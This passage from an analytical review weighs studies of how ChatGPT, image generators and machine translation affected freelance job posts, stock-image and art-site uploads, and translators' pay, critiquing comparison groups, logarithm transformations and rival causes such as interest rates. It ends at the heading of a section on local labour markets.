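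These two studies may not be independent evidence. Neither names its platform, but one dataset has 2,712 skill tags and the other 2,719, and they cover nearly the same months. If both datasets come from the same platform, the studies' agreement shows that the fall in posts doesn't depend on one comparison group, but not that posts also fell on other platforms.

### Disagreement over image work

Demirci and colleagues also measured demand for image work, the category most relevant to illustrators, after image generators arrived in 2022. They used 20 July 2022 as the starting date and kept the same comparison group. Posts for image work fell by 17% over the following year, with an 18% fall in graphic design and a 16% fall in 3D modelling. When they counted only posts up to ChatGPT's release, the overall fall was already about 13%.

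Liu and colleagues found that posts for image work fell by only 0.2% between July and November 2022, relative to markets with little exposure to language models. When they measured from ChatGPT's release, the fall was about 5%, which could be due to chance. The margin of error extends to a fall of about 11%, so it excludes the 17% fall that Demirci and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues suggest that the image generators of the time were not yet capable enough to affect many jobs.

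Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies weight the posts. The working paper by Demirci and colleagues gives each category's share of all posts before and after the tools arrived. Graphic design rose from 22.2% of posts to 24.3%, and the three comparison categories together rose from 12.2% to 13.5%. There were therefore 1.82 graphic design posts for every comparison post before July 2022 and 1.80 afterwards, a fall of 1%. The right-hand column below shows the same calculation for the other categories.

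| Category | Published estimate | Change in posts per comparison post, all countries pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | −30% | −29% |
| Software, app and web development | −21% | −13% |
| Engineering | −10% | −20% |
| Graphic design | −18% | −1% |
| 3D modelling | −16% | −2% |

The two columns differ because the published estimates give 61 countries equal weight, regardless of how many jobs their clients post. They also give audio services, about 1% of posts, the same weight as data entry, nearly 9%. Small categories are also hard to measure because in many countries and weeks there are no audio posts, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Researchers usually add one to every count to avoid this, but that makes falls in small categories look smaller than they are.

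Suppose posts of every kind fall by 30%. In a country with 20 graphic design posts a week, the count falls from 20 to 14, or from 21 to 15 after adding one, which is a fall of 29%. If the same country has one audio post a week on average, the count falls from 1 to 0.7, or from 2 to 1.7 after adding one, which is only 15%. The comparison then gives

$$\frac{15/21}{1.7/2} - 1 \approx -16\%$$

Graphic design appears to have lost 16% relative to audio, although both fell by the same proportion. Data entry has more posts than audio, so the distortion there would be smaller and is unlikely to explain the whole result. But when Demirci and colleagues used a model designed for counts, which doesn't need logarithms of zero, the estimated fall in image work shrank from 17% to 12%. Using another method, they estimated a fall of only 3% in 3D modelling, which could easily be due to chance.

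The evidence that image generators reduced job posts for illustrators and designers is therefore much weaker than the evidence that ChatGPT reduced job posts for writers, since the weighting hardly changes the result for writing.

### From posts to completed jobs and earnings

Demirci and colleagues note that clients award as few as a quarter of the jobs they post. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, instead measured the work that freelancers obtained. They collected the job histories of about 80,000 people on Upwork and followed writers, editors and proofreaders from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, the number of jobs they started each month fell by 2% and their earnings fell by 5.2%, relative to freelancers in less affected occupations.

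For image generators, the researchers used April 2022 as the starting date and compared freelancers offering design, image editing and art with those whose work had little to do with images. The first group's number of jobs fell by 2.1% and their earnings by 5.2%, almost exactly the same as for writers.

A 2% fall in jobs sounds trivial next to a 30% fall in posts, but much of the gap comes from the unit of measurement. In more than four-fifths of the months in the text sample, a freelancer started no job at all. To deal with all those zeros, Hui and colleagues replaced the logarithm with the inverse hyperbolic sine:

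$$\operatorname{asinh}(x) = \ln\left(x + \sqrt{x^2+1}\right)$$

The inverse hyperbolic sine of $x$ behaves like a logarithm when $x$ is large, but almost like $x$ itself when $x$ is close to zero. When a freelancer goes from one job a month to none, the transformed value falls by 0.88. The published estimate of −0.020 therefore corresponds to roughly 0.02 fewer jobs per freelancer per month. The average freelancer in the sample started only 0.35 jobs a month, so the loss is closer to 6% or 7% than to 2%. This fits another result from the study, that the chance of a writer starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, reported as about a tenth of its usual level.

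Liu and colleagues found that posts in the exposed markets fell by 22%, while completed jobs fell by 10%. Before ChatGPT, the average exposed market had about 47 posts and 6 completed jobs a month, so it lost about ten posts a month but less than one completed job. Most of the missing posts would probably never have led to paid work. Clients who were only half-serious about hiring may have been the quickest to try a chatbot instead.

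The same paper reports that the total value of completed contracts fell 31.5%, which is hard to reconcile with a 10% fall in their number, particularly as budgets didn't fall. The likely reason is again the months with no completed contracts. If a small market goes from 2,000 dollars one month to nothing the next, the logarithm drops enormously, and a few such months can dominate the average. The 10% figure is probably a better guide to how much work was lost.

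| Outcome | Study | Compared with | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts for writing | Demirci and colleagues | Data entry, video, audio | −30% |
| Posts for translation | Teutloff and colleagues, reported by CSH | Skills that ChatGPT affects little | −20% to −30% |
| Posts in exposed markets | Liu and colleagues | Less exposed markets | −22% |
| Completed jobs in exposed markets | Liu and colleagues | Less exposed markets | −10% |
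| New jobs per writer | Hui and colleagues | Less affected occupations | −2% as published, about −6% to −7% of the average |

Tracking individual freelancers also misses some of the losses. Hui and colleagues collected the profiles in April 2023, so writers who had already closed their accounts are missing. Those who stayed may have picked up clients from those who left, which would make them look less affected than the occupation as a whole. Counts of job posts avoid this problem because they don't depend on which freelancers are still on the platform.

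The results depend just as much on the comparison group. Hui and colleagues classed only writing, editing and proofreading as affected by ChatGPT, which appears to leave programmers in the comparison group. Demirci and colleagues classed software development as exposed and found that posts for it fell by 21%. Their estimates imply that the measured fall in writing posts would have been about 12%, not 30%, if they had compared writing with software instead of with data entry, video and audio.

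Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) studied translators and web developers on a large platform and found that ChatGPT reduced translators' jobs and earnings but benefited web developers. They explain the difference with an "inflection point", when AI becomes good enough to do a job alone. Improvements in AI help the workers who use it before that point and make them easier to replace after it. They argue that translation had passed this point by the time ChatGPT arrived, while web development had not.

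The result for web developers seems to contradict the fall in software posts. Both could be true if clients posted fewer simple programming jobs while developers with AI completed more of those that remained. But the result shows that it is risky to treat web developers as an unaffected comparison group. If ChatGPT helped them, comparing translators with them would exaggerate the translators' loss.

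### Experienced freelancers and the growing weight of price

Hui and colleagues found that writers with Upwork's "Top Rated" badge lost more jobs and income than those without it. On the paper's transformed scale, the extra fall was 2.4% in jobs and 8.7% in earnings. For designers and artists the badge made no clear difference, but those who had earned more in the past lost more. In the 2023 version of the paper, Hui and colleagues estimated that image workers with above-median past earnings lost an extra 7% of jobs and 14% of income.

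The comparison by badge uses badges held in April 2023, so ChatGPT may already have affected who had one. The comparison by past earnings has a different weakness, because people who have just had an unusually good year tend to do worse the next year anyway. This would bias the result only if it happened more among writers and designers than among top earners in other occupations, which is possible. Teutloff and colleagues also found the largest falls in demand for experienced workers in writing and translation, which makes the pattern more believable.

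Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* suggests a reason for the Upwork study's finding. With AI, less experienced freelancers can produce work close to what only the best could manage before, so clients see less reason to pay extra for a strong reputation.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, the number of contracts per freelancer fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models, relative to unexposed ones. In the last four quarters of the data, the gap was almost 10%. Because the gap grew, initial curiosity about a new tool can't fully explain the losses found in the short studies from 2023.

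To see what clients cared about, Siddiq and Zhang trained a model to predict each freelancer's contracts in each quarter from four parts of their profile: how they describe themselves, their education and experience, their reputation on Upwork, and their hourly rate. They fitted the model with all 16 combinations of these parts and calculated how much each part changed the prediction on average. In the most exposed categories, the combined contribution of the three parts about skill and reputation fell by 7.8% after ChatGPT's release, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%.

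The contributions add up to the predicted number of contracts. Contracts fell by 7%, so the lower contribution from skills partly reflects the overall fall in demand. The rise in the contribution of price is more informative because it goes against that fall. However, the contribution of price was already changing before ChatGPT arrived, by about a seventh of the later effect.

A more direct test is whether clients moved toward cheaper freelancers. In the last four quarters, the lead of freelancers with strong profiles over those with weak ones shrank by an extra 10% in the most exposed categories, and the lead of higher-priced freelancers over cheaper ones shrank by an extra 8%. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, the shift toward cheaper freelancers was only 3% and could be due to chance, so the shift seems recent.

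The hourly rates come from a single snapshot of profiles in March 2026. Freelancers who lost work, cut their rates and then won clients back would be counted as cheap for the whole period, which could exaggerate the shift toward cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang checked and found that rates change little over time. If they are right about the shift, experienced freelancers may lose income even where the number of contracts holds up, because clients no longer pay as much extra for a reputation built over years.

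Liu and colleagues found that freelancers with top ratings or good past earnings moved further into programming, which ChatGPT had made easier to learn. Earnings fell by about 21% among exposed freelancers who did not increase their share of programming bids, but showed no clear fall among those who did. However, people who can switch to programming may be more adaptable in general and might have done better anyway. Switching also does not help illustrators who want to keep illustrating.

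### Comparison groups that AI also affected

All these estimates depend on a comparison group of work that AI is assumed not to have affected. Brookings lists administrative services, video editing and data entry as work on which the first tools should have had little or no direct effect. Demirci and colleagues used data entry, video and audio work for comparison. These were sensible choices in 2022, but this work was never certain to be unaffected. A chatbot can copy details from an email into a table, which is ordinary data entry.

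If AI changed posts in the comparison group by a proportion $c$, the true effect is

$$\text{True effect} = (1 + \text{estimate}) \times (1 + c) - 1$$

Take the 21% fall in automation-prone work. If ChatGPT also eliminated 5% of posts in the comparison group, the true fall was

$$0.79 \times 0.95 - 1 \approx -25\%$$

Hui and colleagues defend their estimates by arguing that, if ChatGPT also harmed their comparison group, the estimates are a lower bound on the true loss.

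But AI can also increase demand for work in a comparison group. A company that gets free scripts from ChatGPT may commission more videos. On the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, video services rose from 2.9% of posts before ChatGPT to 3.9% afterwards. Nobody knows why, and it may have nothing to do with AI. If ChatGPT did raise posts in the comparison group by 10%, however, the true fall in automation-prone work was only

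$$0.79 \times 1.10 - 1 \approx -13\%$$

The published estimates are therefore not guaranteed to be lower bounds.

The problem gets worse with time, because AI can now generate video and audio too. A study that used video and audio freelancers as the unaffected group in 2026 would be comparing one exposed group with another, and might find no effect even if both had lost half their work.

Siddiq and Zhang gave every category a score for its exposure to language models, rather than choosing a fixed group. On a scale from 0 to 1, photography scores 0.02 and legal translation 0.80. Like other indices built for language models, this one leaves out image generators. It therefore counts photographers as barely exposed, and any work they lost to AI makes the harm to translators look smaller.

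Demirci and colleagues also used very few comparison groups. They had data on more than a million posts, but they estimated ChatGPT's effect on writing by comparing one category with three others. Anything unusual that happened in 2023 to data entry, one of the three, would change the estimate. Liu and colleagues used about a thousand markets, so an unusual change in one of them would affect their estimate much less.

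### Interest rates and other rival causes

Comparing types of work within one platform removes the effect of any shock that affects all its users equally, such as a rise in fees. A shock unrelated to AI could still bias the comparison if it affected writing or design more than data entry.

Rising interest rates could have reduced demand for freelance writers more than for data-entry workers. If so, job posts for the two groups should have started to diverge in the roughly eight months between the first rate rises and ChatGPT's release. Demirci and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both found no clear divergence until after the release. A delayed effect of interest rates remains possible, but it would have had to begin by coincidence at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

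Liu and colleagues also reran their analysis with a false release date of 30 November 2021 and found no effect. This rules out a regular end-of-year dip in writing jobs. It doesn't rule out an effect from rising interest rates, because the rerun covered the period only up to August 2022, a few months after rates began to rise.

In Siddiq and Zhang's data, which cover a longer period, the gap between exposed and unexposed categories was wider between April 2025 and March 2026 than in the period after ChatGPT as a whole, even though the Federal Reserve started cutting interest rates in September 2024. If high rates had caused the gap, it should eventually have narrowed. But the effects of earlier rises can last for years, and many other things changed between 2022 and 2026.

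For image work, timing is much less help in separating the effects of AI and interest rates, because the first rate rises and the first image generators came so close together. Hui and colleagues also use an early starting date, April 2022, whereas Demirci and colleagues date the first public release of an image generator to 20 July. Counting the months in between as "after" should dilute any effect of AI, but it would capture any effect of interest rates in full.

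The fall in cryptocurrency prices may also have reduced image work in 2022. Demirci and colleagues excluded crypto jobs because a downturn in that industry was driving the number of posts. But some clients who wanted images for an NFT collection may have posted the job under graphic design. If many did, posts for designers would have fallen that summer even without Midjourney.

These data can't easily show whether the end of the pandemic boom explains the fall in demand for writing. Online freelancing grew during the lockdowns, and none of the datasets starts before 2021, so they don't show what normal demand looked like. The similar trends before ChatGPT's release make a sudden correction in writing less likely. However, Demirci and colleagues dropped social media marketing, search engine optimisation and statistical analysis because those categories had not moved in parallel with the comparison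 group. Dropping them makes trends across the platform look more similar than they were, although the researchers found that including them made little difference to the estimates.

Posts can also fall because clients have gone elsewhere. A company might move to a rival platform or directly hire a writer it found on Upwork, which removes a post from the platform without reducing the amount of work commissioned. This would bias the results only if clients who need writers leave more often than clients who need data entry. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that freelancers rarely use several platforms at once and that online and offline hiring are poor substitutes, but that research predates ChatGPT.

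Liu and colleagues had no data on which clients or freelancers used ChatGPT, so they could not show what clients did instead of posting jobs. A stronger study would link each client's posts to its use of AI and check whether clients that adopted it stopped hiring. Even without that evidence, direct substitution is the best explanation for the fall in writing posts, mainly because the fall began after ChatGPT's release and was largest in the tasks that ChatGPT does most easily.

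### What falling posts say about salaried jobs

A 30% fall in writing posts does not imply that 30% of staff writers will lose their jobs. Even on the platforms, completed work fell much less than posts did. Platform work is also rarely a full-time job. The average freelancer in the Upwork sample earned around 200 dollars a month there, counting the months without work. Liu and colleagues report that 92% of the freelancers on the platform they studied come from developing economies. If an American company stops commissioning them, American employment statistics do not record the loss.

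Salaried jobs also combine many tasks. A freelancer may be hired to draw one icon, while a staff designer also attends meetings, revises other people's drafts and knows what the client has disliked before. If simple graphics take up 30% of a staff designer's week and an image generator halves that time, the employer saves 15% of the designer's hours. A company with one designer would still need that designer. A company with 20 could manage with 17, but it might wait for three people to leave, or ask all 20 to produce more. Hui and colleagues warn for similar reasons that the size of their estimates may not carry over to traditional employment.

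Platforms may still give an early warning of job losses among employees. Employers can discover, as clients may have, that a chatbot can write an acceptable product description, and they may then decide not to replace a writer who resigns. The gap in the Upwork data has grown since 2022, which suggests that the effects take years to develop even where contracts last only days. They could take longer in companies with permanent staff.

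Cutting freelance work can also protect salaried staff, at least for a while. A publisher that used to commission small illustrations from freelancers may ask its staff designer to make them with an image generator. The freelancers lose that work, the designer takes on more, and the publisher's payroll stays the same.

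## Studies of stock-image and art-sharing sites

Stock libraries and art-sharing sites keep a dated record of every picture people upload, and some also record which pictures buyers license or viewers save. Several launched an image generator or changed their rules on AI images on a known date. This allows a cleaner comparison than on freelance platforms, where image generators reached every client within months of the first interest rate rises. The records are weaker evidence about employment, because an upload isn't a job and many uploads never earn anything.

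### What a rule change can isolate

Studying the effects of AI's general arrival requires guessing which kinds of work it affects. When a site allows AI images in some categories but not others, its rule determines which group is exposed to AI and which serves as the comparison. As on the freelance platforms, an advertising slump would bias the comparison only if it hit one group harder than the other. Here, that difference would also have to begin at about the time of the rule change.

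Comparing image categories after a rule change can show whether AI images crowd out human-made ones within a site, but it captures very little of the loss from customers who replace the site with AI. If a magazine cancels its stock subscription because its designers now generate their own pictures, it stops licensing pictures in every category, so a comparison between categories misses the loss. Artists may also react to the rule itself, for instance by leaving in protest, even if no AI image competes with theirs.

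### A stock library that opened some markets to AI

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large marketplace with almost half a billion stock images and videos. Buyers pay a monthly subscription, every image costs the same, and the artist receives 33% of the net price. In December 2022 the marketplace announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, and the rule took effect six months later. Mainly for copyright reasons, it excluded AI images from its "editorial" content, which shows real brands or illustrates the news.

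Goldberg and Lam collected 3.3 million images that appeared under 1,841 narrow search terms and treated each term as a small market. They used 395 brand names as the comparison group. A search for a brand such as Starbucks or Chanel returned mostly pictures that AI was not allowed to make, while a search for "tennis ball" could also return pictures that AI was allowed to make.

The method relies on sellers labeling AI images honestly. The marketplace screens uploads for AI and suspends sellers who lie, and sellers gain little by lying because all images cost the same. Any mislabeled AI images that the screening missed would count as human-made and make the loss to other artists look smaller.

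*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gave newer estimates from the same research. The table compares the two versions, with the 2025 results converted from logarithms.

| Change relative to branded markets | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| All new images | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| All active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Active artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
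| All sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

Some summaries give smaller growth figures. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, an article for Stanford's business school, reports 78% more images and 39% more sales, but these are the 2025 paper's logarithmic coefficients, which have not been converted to percentage changes.

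The growth estimates changed a great deal between versions, but the estimated losses for artists working without AI changed by only a few percentage points. In 2025 the researchers emphasised that AI had added variety to the marketplace, but in the 2026 version they report that AI images cluster in a narrow range, which may limit their value to buyers, and that artists working without AI moved into niches.

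Suppose the markets open to AI would otherwise have had 100 active artists, 100 new images and 100 sales a month. Applying the 2026 percentages gives 147 artists, 71 of them working without AI; 236 new images, 85 of them human-made; and 182 sales, 72 of them for human-made images. These totals are rough because the percentages are averages over many markets of different sizes.

More people were therefore selling pictures than if the rule had not changed, but the losses fell on those who worked without AI. Some of the 29 missing artists may have switched to AI rather than left. Those who carried on without it each uploaded about 20% more images (85/71) but made roughly the same number of sales (72/71). Goldberg and Lam found signs that mainly the weaker artists left. Their departure alone should have raised average sales among those who stayed, so the lack of a rise suggests the remaining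 artists lost sales too.

### The fall that began before AI images arrived

In the 2025 version, uploads of human-made images fell by about 14% in the six months after the announcement, when hardly any AI images were on sale. Once AI images arrived, the fall grew to 20%. About two-thirds of the fall in uploads therefore happened before AI images on the site could have caused it.

Artists may have quit in anticipation or because they objected to the decision. Goldberg and Lam searched contributors' forums and found complaints about the policy, but no discussion of people quitting over it. Image generators elsewhere may also have started to take customers who wanted generic pictures.

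Unlike uploads, sales of human-made images fell mostly after AI images went on sale. They were down by about 13% in the first six months and 32% afterwards. This timing makes the sales figures better evidence of crowd-out than the upload figures.

The marketplace doesn't publish sale dates, however. Goldberg and Lam could see only whether an image had ever sold, so they assumed that any sale took place in the month of publication. When they instead spread sales over later months, using the delays observed in a smaller sample, the estimated increase in total sales shrank from 48% to 13%. The estimated fall in sales of human-made images changed little, from 32% to 34%. The fall is therefore fairly certain, but the size of the whole market's growth is much less certain.

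The comparison group is also imperfect. Before the change, 82% of new images in the branded markets sold, compared with 24% in the others, so the two groups were very different even though their trends were similar. Artists could also have responded to the rule by photographing more branded products, which would raise uploads in the comparison group and exaggerate the fall elsewhere. In a version of the analysis designed to favour branded markets with dissimilar images, the estimated fall in human-made uploads was 13% instead of 20%.

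Human-made uploads fell more in the markets where AI images increased less, the reverse of what might be expected if AI images were pushing human-made ones out. In the smaller markets, total uploads rose by about 160% and human-made uploads fell by 13%, while in the larger ones total uploads rose by 85% and human-made uploads fell by 25%. Markets for pictures of people also had more growth but smaller losses than markets for other subjects.

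Goldberg and Lam offer reasons for both patterns. Artists in large markets already faced more competition, so more of the weaker ones may have left. Pictures of people require a signed release from the model. A release is harder to arrange for a generated face, so the requirement may protect photographers who work with real models. Both reasons are plausible, but more AI did not consistently go with fewer human-made uploads.

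### Pixiv and the arrival of NovelAI

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied how the launch of an outside tool affected Pixiv, the largest site for art in the style of Japanese animation and comics. On 3 October 2022, the American company Anlatan added an image generator to its subscription service NovelAI, which started at about 10 dollars a month. Other generators already existed, but this one was unusually good at Pixiv's style.

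The tool was much less useful for comics, in which a character's hair and clothes must look the same from panel to panel. By November, AI accounted for about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics. Kim and colleagues therefore compared about 675,000 illustrators with 60,000 comic artists over the period from April 2021 to March 2023. All of them had posted before the launch.

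Illustrators' monthly posts fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists', or by 11.3% when counting only posts made without AI. Fewer than 0.5% of the existing illustrators switched mainly to AI, so nearly all the AI images came from newcomers. These newcomers each posted about 15 pictures a month, ten times as many as the existing illustrators did.

The change in posting varied widely among illustrators. The most prolific 1% cut their posts by about 15%, while the least active half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may help less experienced artists with sketches or details, a use that Pixiv's AI label doesn't capture.

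Kim and colleagues also report a larger fall in posts, 14.3%, among commercial illustrators, defined as those who link to a shop or paid subscription in at least half their posts. This fall is measured against commercial comic artists, so it does not show that professionals suffered most. Commercial comic artists' posts rose by about 12% relative to those of other comic artists, which accounts for the larger fall. The coefficients imply that commercial illustrators' posts also rose relative to those of other illustrators, by about 6%.

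### Bookmarks and flooded franchises

Illustrators may have posted less because they lost their audience or for other reasons. To distinguish these, Kim and colleagues counted how many users bookmarked each post every month. Bookmarks per illustration fell by 28.5% to 32.4% relative to comics. Illustrators use that attention to sell subscriptions, books and commissions, so the loss could eventually reduce their income.

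AI images may not account for the whole fall. They made up 22% of new illustrations and received slightly fewer bookmarks each than other recent illustrations. If viewers had divided the same number of bookmarks among more pictures, human-made illustrations would have lost about a fifth of theirs. The rest of the fall could be due to a change in how people browsed, or to comics gaining attention for reasons unrelated to AI.

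Another test uses the fact that most Pixiv artists draw characters from existing games and comics. AI images flooded some of these franchises and left others almost untouched. For each franchise $j$, Kim and colleagues calculated

$$\text{AI share}_j = \frac{\text{monthly AI illustrations after the launch}}{\text{monthly illustrations before the launch}}$$

The ratio was highest for the game *Genshin Impact* and close to zero for *Detective Conan*. The researchers then estimated the fall for illustrators relative to comic artists within each franchise. This removes the effect of changes in a franchise's popularity, provided they affect illustrations and comics alike.

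Bookmarks fell much more in the flooded franchises. Comparing a franchise where AI images equalled half the previous output with one that had none, the estimates imply an extra fall of about 45%:

$$e^{-1.204 \times 0.5} - 1 \approx -45\%$$

For posts, the same calculation gives only −7%, and the relationship is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.075). The test is therefore strong evidence that AI images drew viewers away from illustrators, but only weak evidence that competition made illustrators post less.

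The illustrators most exposed to AI also changed what they drew. They used fewer of the descriptive tags common on AI images and worked on a wider range of franchises. Post counts don't measure the effort this took, because an artist who has to learn a new set of characters may still post as often as before.

### Withholding work or losing it

DeviantArt, another large art-sharing site, launched an image generator called DreamUp on 11 November 2022. The site initially included members' art in the tool's training data unless they opted out, but reversed that default two days later after protests. An artist might therefore have stopped posting to keep new work away from AI, while still drawing as much as before.

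*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 artists who make jewellery, dolls, woodwork and other crafts. All had appeared in the site's daily selection of featured work, and the study excluded artists who used AI. After DreamUp's launch, digital artists posted 21% fewer works than they would have if their output had followed the craft artists' trend. Other estimates of the drop ranged from 10% to 19%, and not all were statistically significant.

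To check whether the artists had stopped working, Lin followed 1,467 of them who also had professional or business accounts on Instagram. Digital artists in this group posted 24% fewer works on DeviantArt but only 6% fewer on Instagram, a change that could easily be due to chance. If they had lost the time, money or motivation to make art, their Instagram posts should have fallen as well. Lin concluded that they were still making art but withholding it from DeviantArt.

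The comparison is clever but not decisive. The Instagram estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 18%, and the DeviantArt estimate for this smaller group is only weakly significant. Instagram posts may also include older works or repeated pictures, so an artist with less paid work could keep posting as often.

Audience figures support Lin's interpretation. Views per work showed no clear change, although that estimate is very uncertain. The number of users who marked a work as a favourite, the nearest equivalent to a Pixiv bookmark, fell by about 6%, with a margin of error that reaches 21%, so a fall as large as Pixiv's is unlikely. In slides from a later presentation, Lin (2025) attributed the drop in posts to anger or fear of future competition rather than to attention already lost.

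Lin's data may also miss the artists who reacted most strongly, because some had deleted their accounts before data collection began. The true fall on DeviantArt was therefore probably larger. Leaving out artists who adopted AI is also a problem, because adoption was partly a response to the new tools. The remaining digital artists may be unusually opposed to AI and so more likely to withhold their work.

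Compass Lexecon's *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (2026) reports that Huang, Fu and Ghose found a similar reaction on two Chinese art sites. Artists became less active on Lofter after it launched an image generator and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art. Lofter opened its tool on 6 March 2023 and had withdrawn it by 8 March, according to the study's appendix, *Platform AI Policies*.

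A tool available for two days can't have produced enough images to ruin any artist's market. Huang, Fu and Ghose attribute the change to what artists believed about each site's stance on AI. The two decisions came less than two weeks apart and activity moved in opposite directions, so a shock that affected all Chinese artists is unlikely to explain the change. Fu (2026) adds in a conference summary of the study that the increase after the ban lasted at least in the short term.

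The clearest case of contributors withholding work comes from Unsplash, a stock-photo site that released some of its contributors' pictures for AI research in 2020. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues studied the release in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*. Lin reports that the contributors whose pictures were in the dataset cut their new uploads by about 40% and were more likely to leave. Competition from AI-generated photographs can't explain this, because capable image generators didn't exist yet.

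These reactions are effects of AI, but they aren't attributable job losses as long as the artist keeps the same paid work. They may lead to losses later. Companies look for artists on DeviantArt, so someone who hides new work there may miss a commission.

### How well the rival explanations fit

Higher interest rates would not explain why buyers switched to AI images at the same price, though they could have reduced overall demand for stock images by squeezing marketing budgets. In the markets open to AI, total sales rose after the announcement while sales of human-made images fell. The branded and other markets had also moved together during the year before the announcement, a period that included most of the 2022 rate rises.

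The evidence is weakest for the six months before AI images went on sale. Generic pictures are used mainly for marketing, while branded ones also illustrate the news, so a delayed advertising slump could have hurt the generic markets first. This could explain some of the early fall in uploads and sales, but it would not easily explain the much larger fall in sales of human-made images that followed.

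Most people post on Pixiv for free, so interest rates could have had little direct effect on them. The Bank of Japan also kept its main rate below zero throughout the study period. About half of Pixiv's users live outside Japan, and some of their clients may have faced higher rates, but it isn't clear why that would lead viewers to bookmark fewer drawings of *Genshin Impact* than of *Detective Conan*.

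The end of the pandemic is a more serious alternative explanation. People who had started drawing during lockdowns may have lost interest, although this should have affected comic artists too. The return of in-person fairs could have affected illustrators and comic artists differently. Kim and colleagues note that comics and illustrations diverged in August 2022, when the Comic Market held its first summer fair since the Covid break. NovelAI launched two months later. If later fairs also encouraged comic artists to post and fans to look at comics, the estimated losses for illustrators are too large.

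For DeviantArt, the Instagram results count against both explanations. Artists with less money, or less spare time after the lockdowns, would have had no reason to cut back on only one site. However, the craft artists posted slightly more after DreamUp's launch, so part of the 21% gap may come from that increase rather than from digital artists posting less.

### Uploads as a measure of employment

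An upload is not evidence that anyone paid for the picture. In Goldberg and Lam's data, 73% of the stock images had never sold. On Pixiv, the median illustrator posted about once a month, and only 2.3% of illustrators met the study's definition of commercial. If hobbyists stop posting, the number of pictures falls without any job losses.

Even for professionals, uploads and paid work can move in opposite directions. An illustrator who loses a regular client may post more often to attract another. One who joins a game studio may post less, because the studio owns the drawings or the new job leaves no time for personal work. A 10% fall in posts is therefore compatible with a large loss of income, no loss or even a gain.

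None of these studies measures an artist's total earnings. Pixiv illustrators may sell subscriptions on Patreon or take commissions through another site, and stock photographers often sell the same pictures through several libraries. Someone who leaves a marketplace after it allows AI images may still sell elsewhere. Kim and colleagues' data also end six months after NovelAI's launch, which is too soon to show whether artists who lost bookmarks went on to lose subscribers.

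The stock library's sales figures are the closest measure of paid work in these studies. Goldberg and Lam give the example of a $30 plan for ten images, which pays an artist about $1 a month for each image a buyer uses. At that rate, a photographer with 200 images in use would earn $200 a month, and a 28% fall would reduce that by $56. A loss of that size may not change a part-time contributor's employment.

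The 28% applies to newly uploaded images. Many contributors also earn royalties from pictures they uploaded years ago, which the study doesn't cover. A photographer with a large archive could lose far more income than the figures for new uploads suggest if AI images push old pictures down the search results, or less if regular buyers keep using the same pictures.

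## Translators and machine translation across local labour markets

Translators faced capable AI long before interest rates rose, whereas illustrators faced both within a few months. Google launched Google Translate in 2006, released it as a phone app in 2010 and rebuilt it on neural networks in 2016. The Federal Reserve kept interest rates close to zero for most of the years between 2010 and 2021. If translators lost work in that period, high interest rates are unlikely to have been the main cause.

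### From translating to correcting

Agencies that once paid for fresh translation now often pay for post-editing, the correction of a machine's draft. In the Financial Times newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation* (June 2026), Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, said that one big agency cut its offer from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. In the same newsletter, a translator of legal and financial texts said that agencies in her field cut their rates per word by about half.

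Agencies expect correcting a machine translation to be much faster than translating from scratch. Many translators dispute this, because they have to read the original alongside the machine's version, and fluent mistakes are easy to miss. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how agencies treat the machine's draft as mostly complete and leave the translator to "fix" it. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) blames the way companies use the technology more than the technology itself. The low rates are still an effect of machine translation in the counterfactual sense, since without it there would be no machine drafts to correct.

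Pay per word can fall while the number of translators holds steady, because that number depends on two other things:

$$\text{Translators needed} = \frac{\text{words that clients order}}{\text{words that each translator handles}}$$

Understanding AI's 2023 article *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* quotes an analyst's estimate that post-editing costs about 60% as much as ordinary translation. At that ratio, a translator who earns 10 cents a word, or $50 an hour at 500 words an hour, would earn about 6 cents a word for post-editing.

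| Words corrected per hour | Hourly pay | Translators needed for the same number of words | Translators needed for 50% more words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $30 | 100 | 150 |
| 750 | $45 | 67 | 100 |
| 1,000 | $60 | 50 | 75 |

If translators work 50% faster and a 40% lower price per word persuades clients to order 50% more words, employment stays the same but hourly pay falls by 10%. If correcting machine output is no faster than translating, employment could rise by half while hourly pay falls by 40%. Steady employment is therefore poor evidence that translators are doing well.

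Official US figures seem to fit this account. According to Understanding AI, the number of interpreters and translators rose 19% between 2010 and 2021, while their median pay fell 8% after inflation, from $60,357 to $55,483. But the pay figure leaves out the self-employed and depends heavily on the choice of final year. WageDex's *Interpreters and Translators Salary*, which reproduces the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series, shows median pay falling 6% in 2021 and rising 9% in 2022. Adjusted for inflation, the 2020 median was about $61,500, slightly more than in 2010.

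A median also doesn't show how pay differs between translators. Pym and Torres-Simón (2021) found that pay already varied widely, and they saw some signs that automation could widen the gap in parts of the market. A translator who specialises in contracts may keep a good rate while a subtitler's rate falls by two-thirds.

### The comparison of 695 local labour markets

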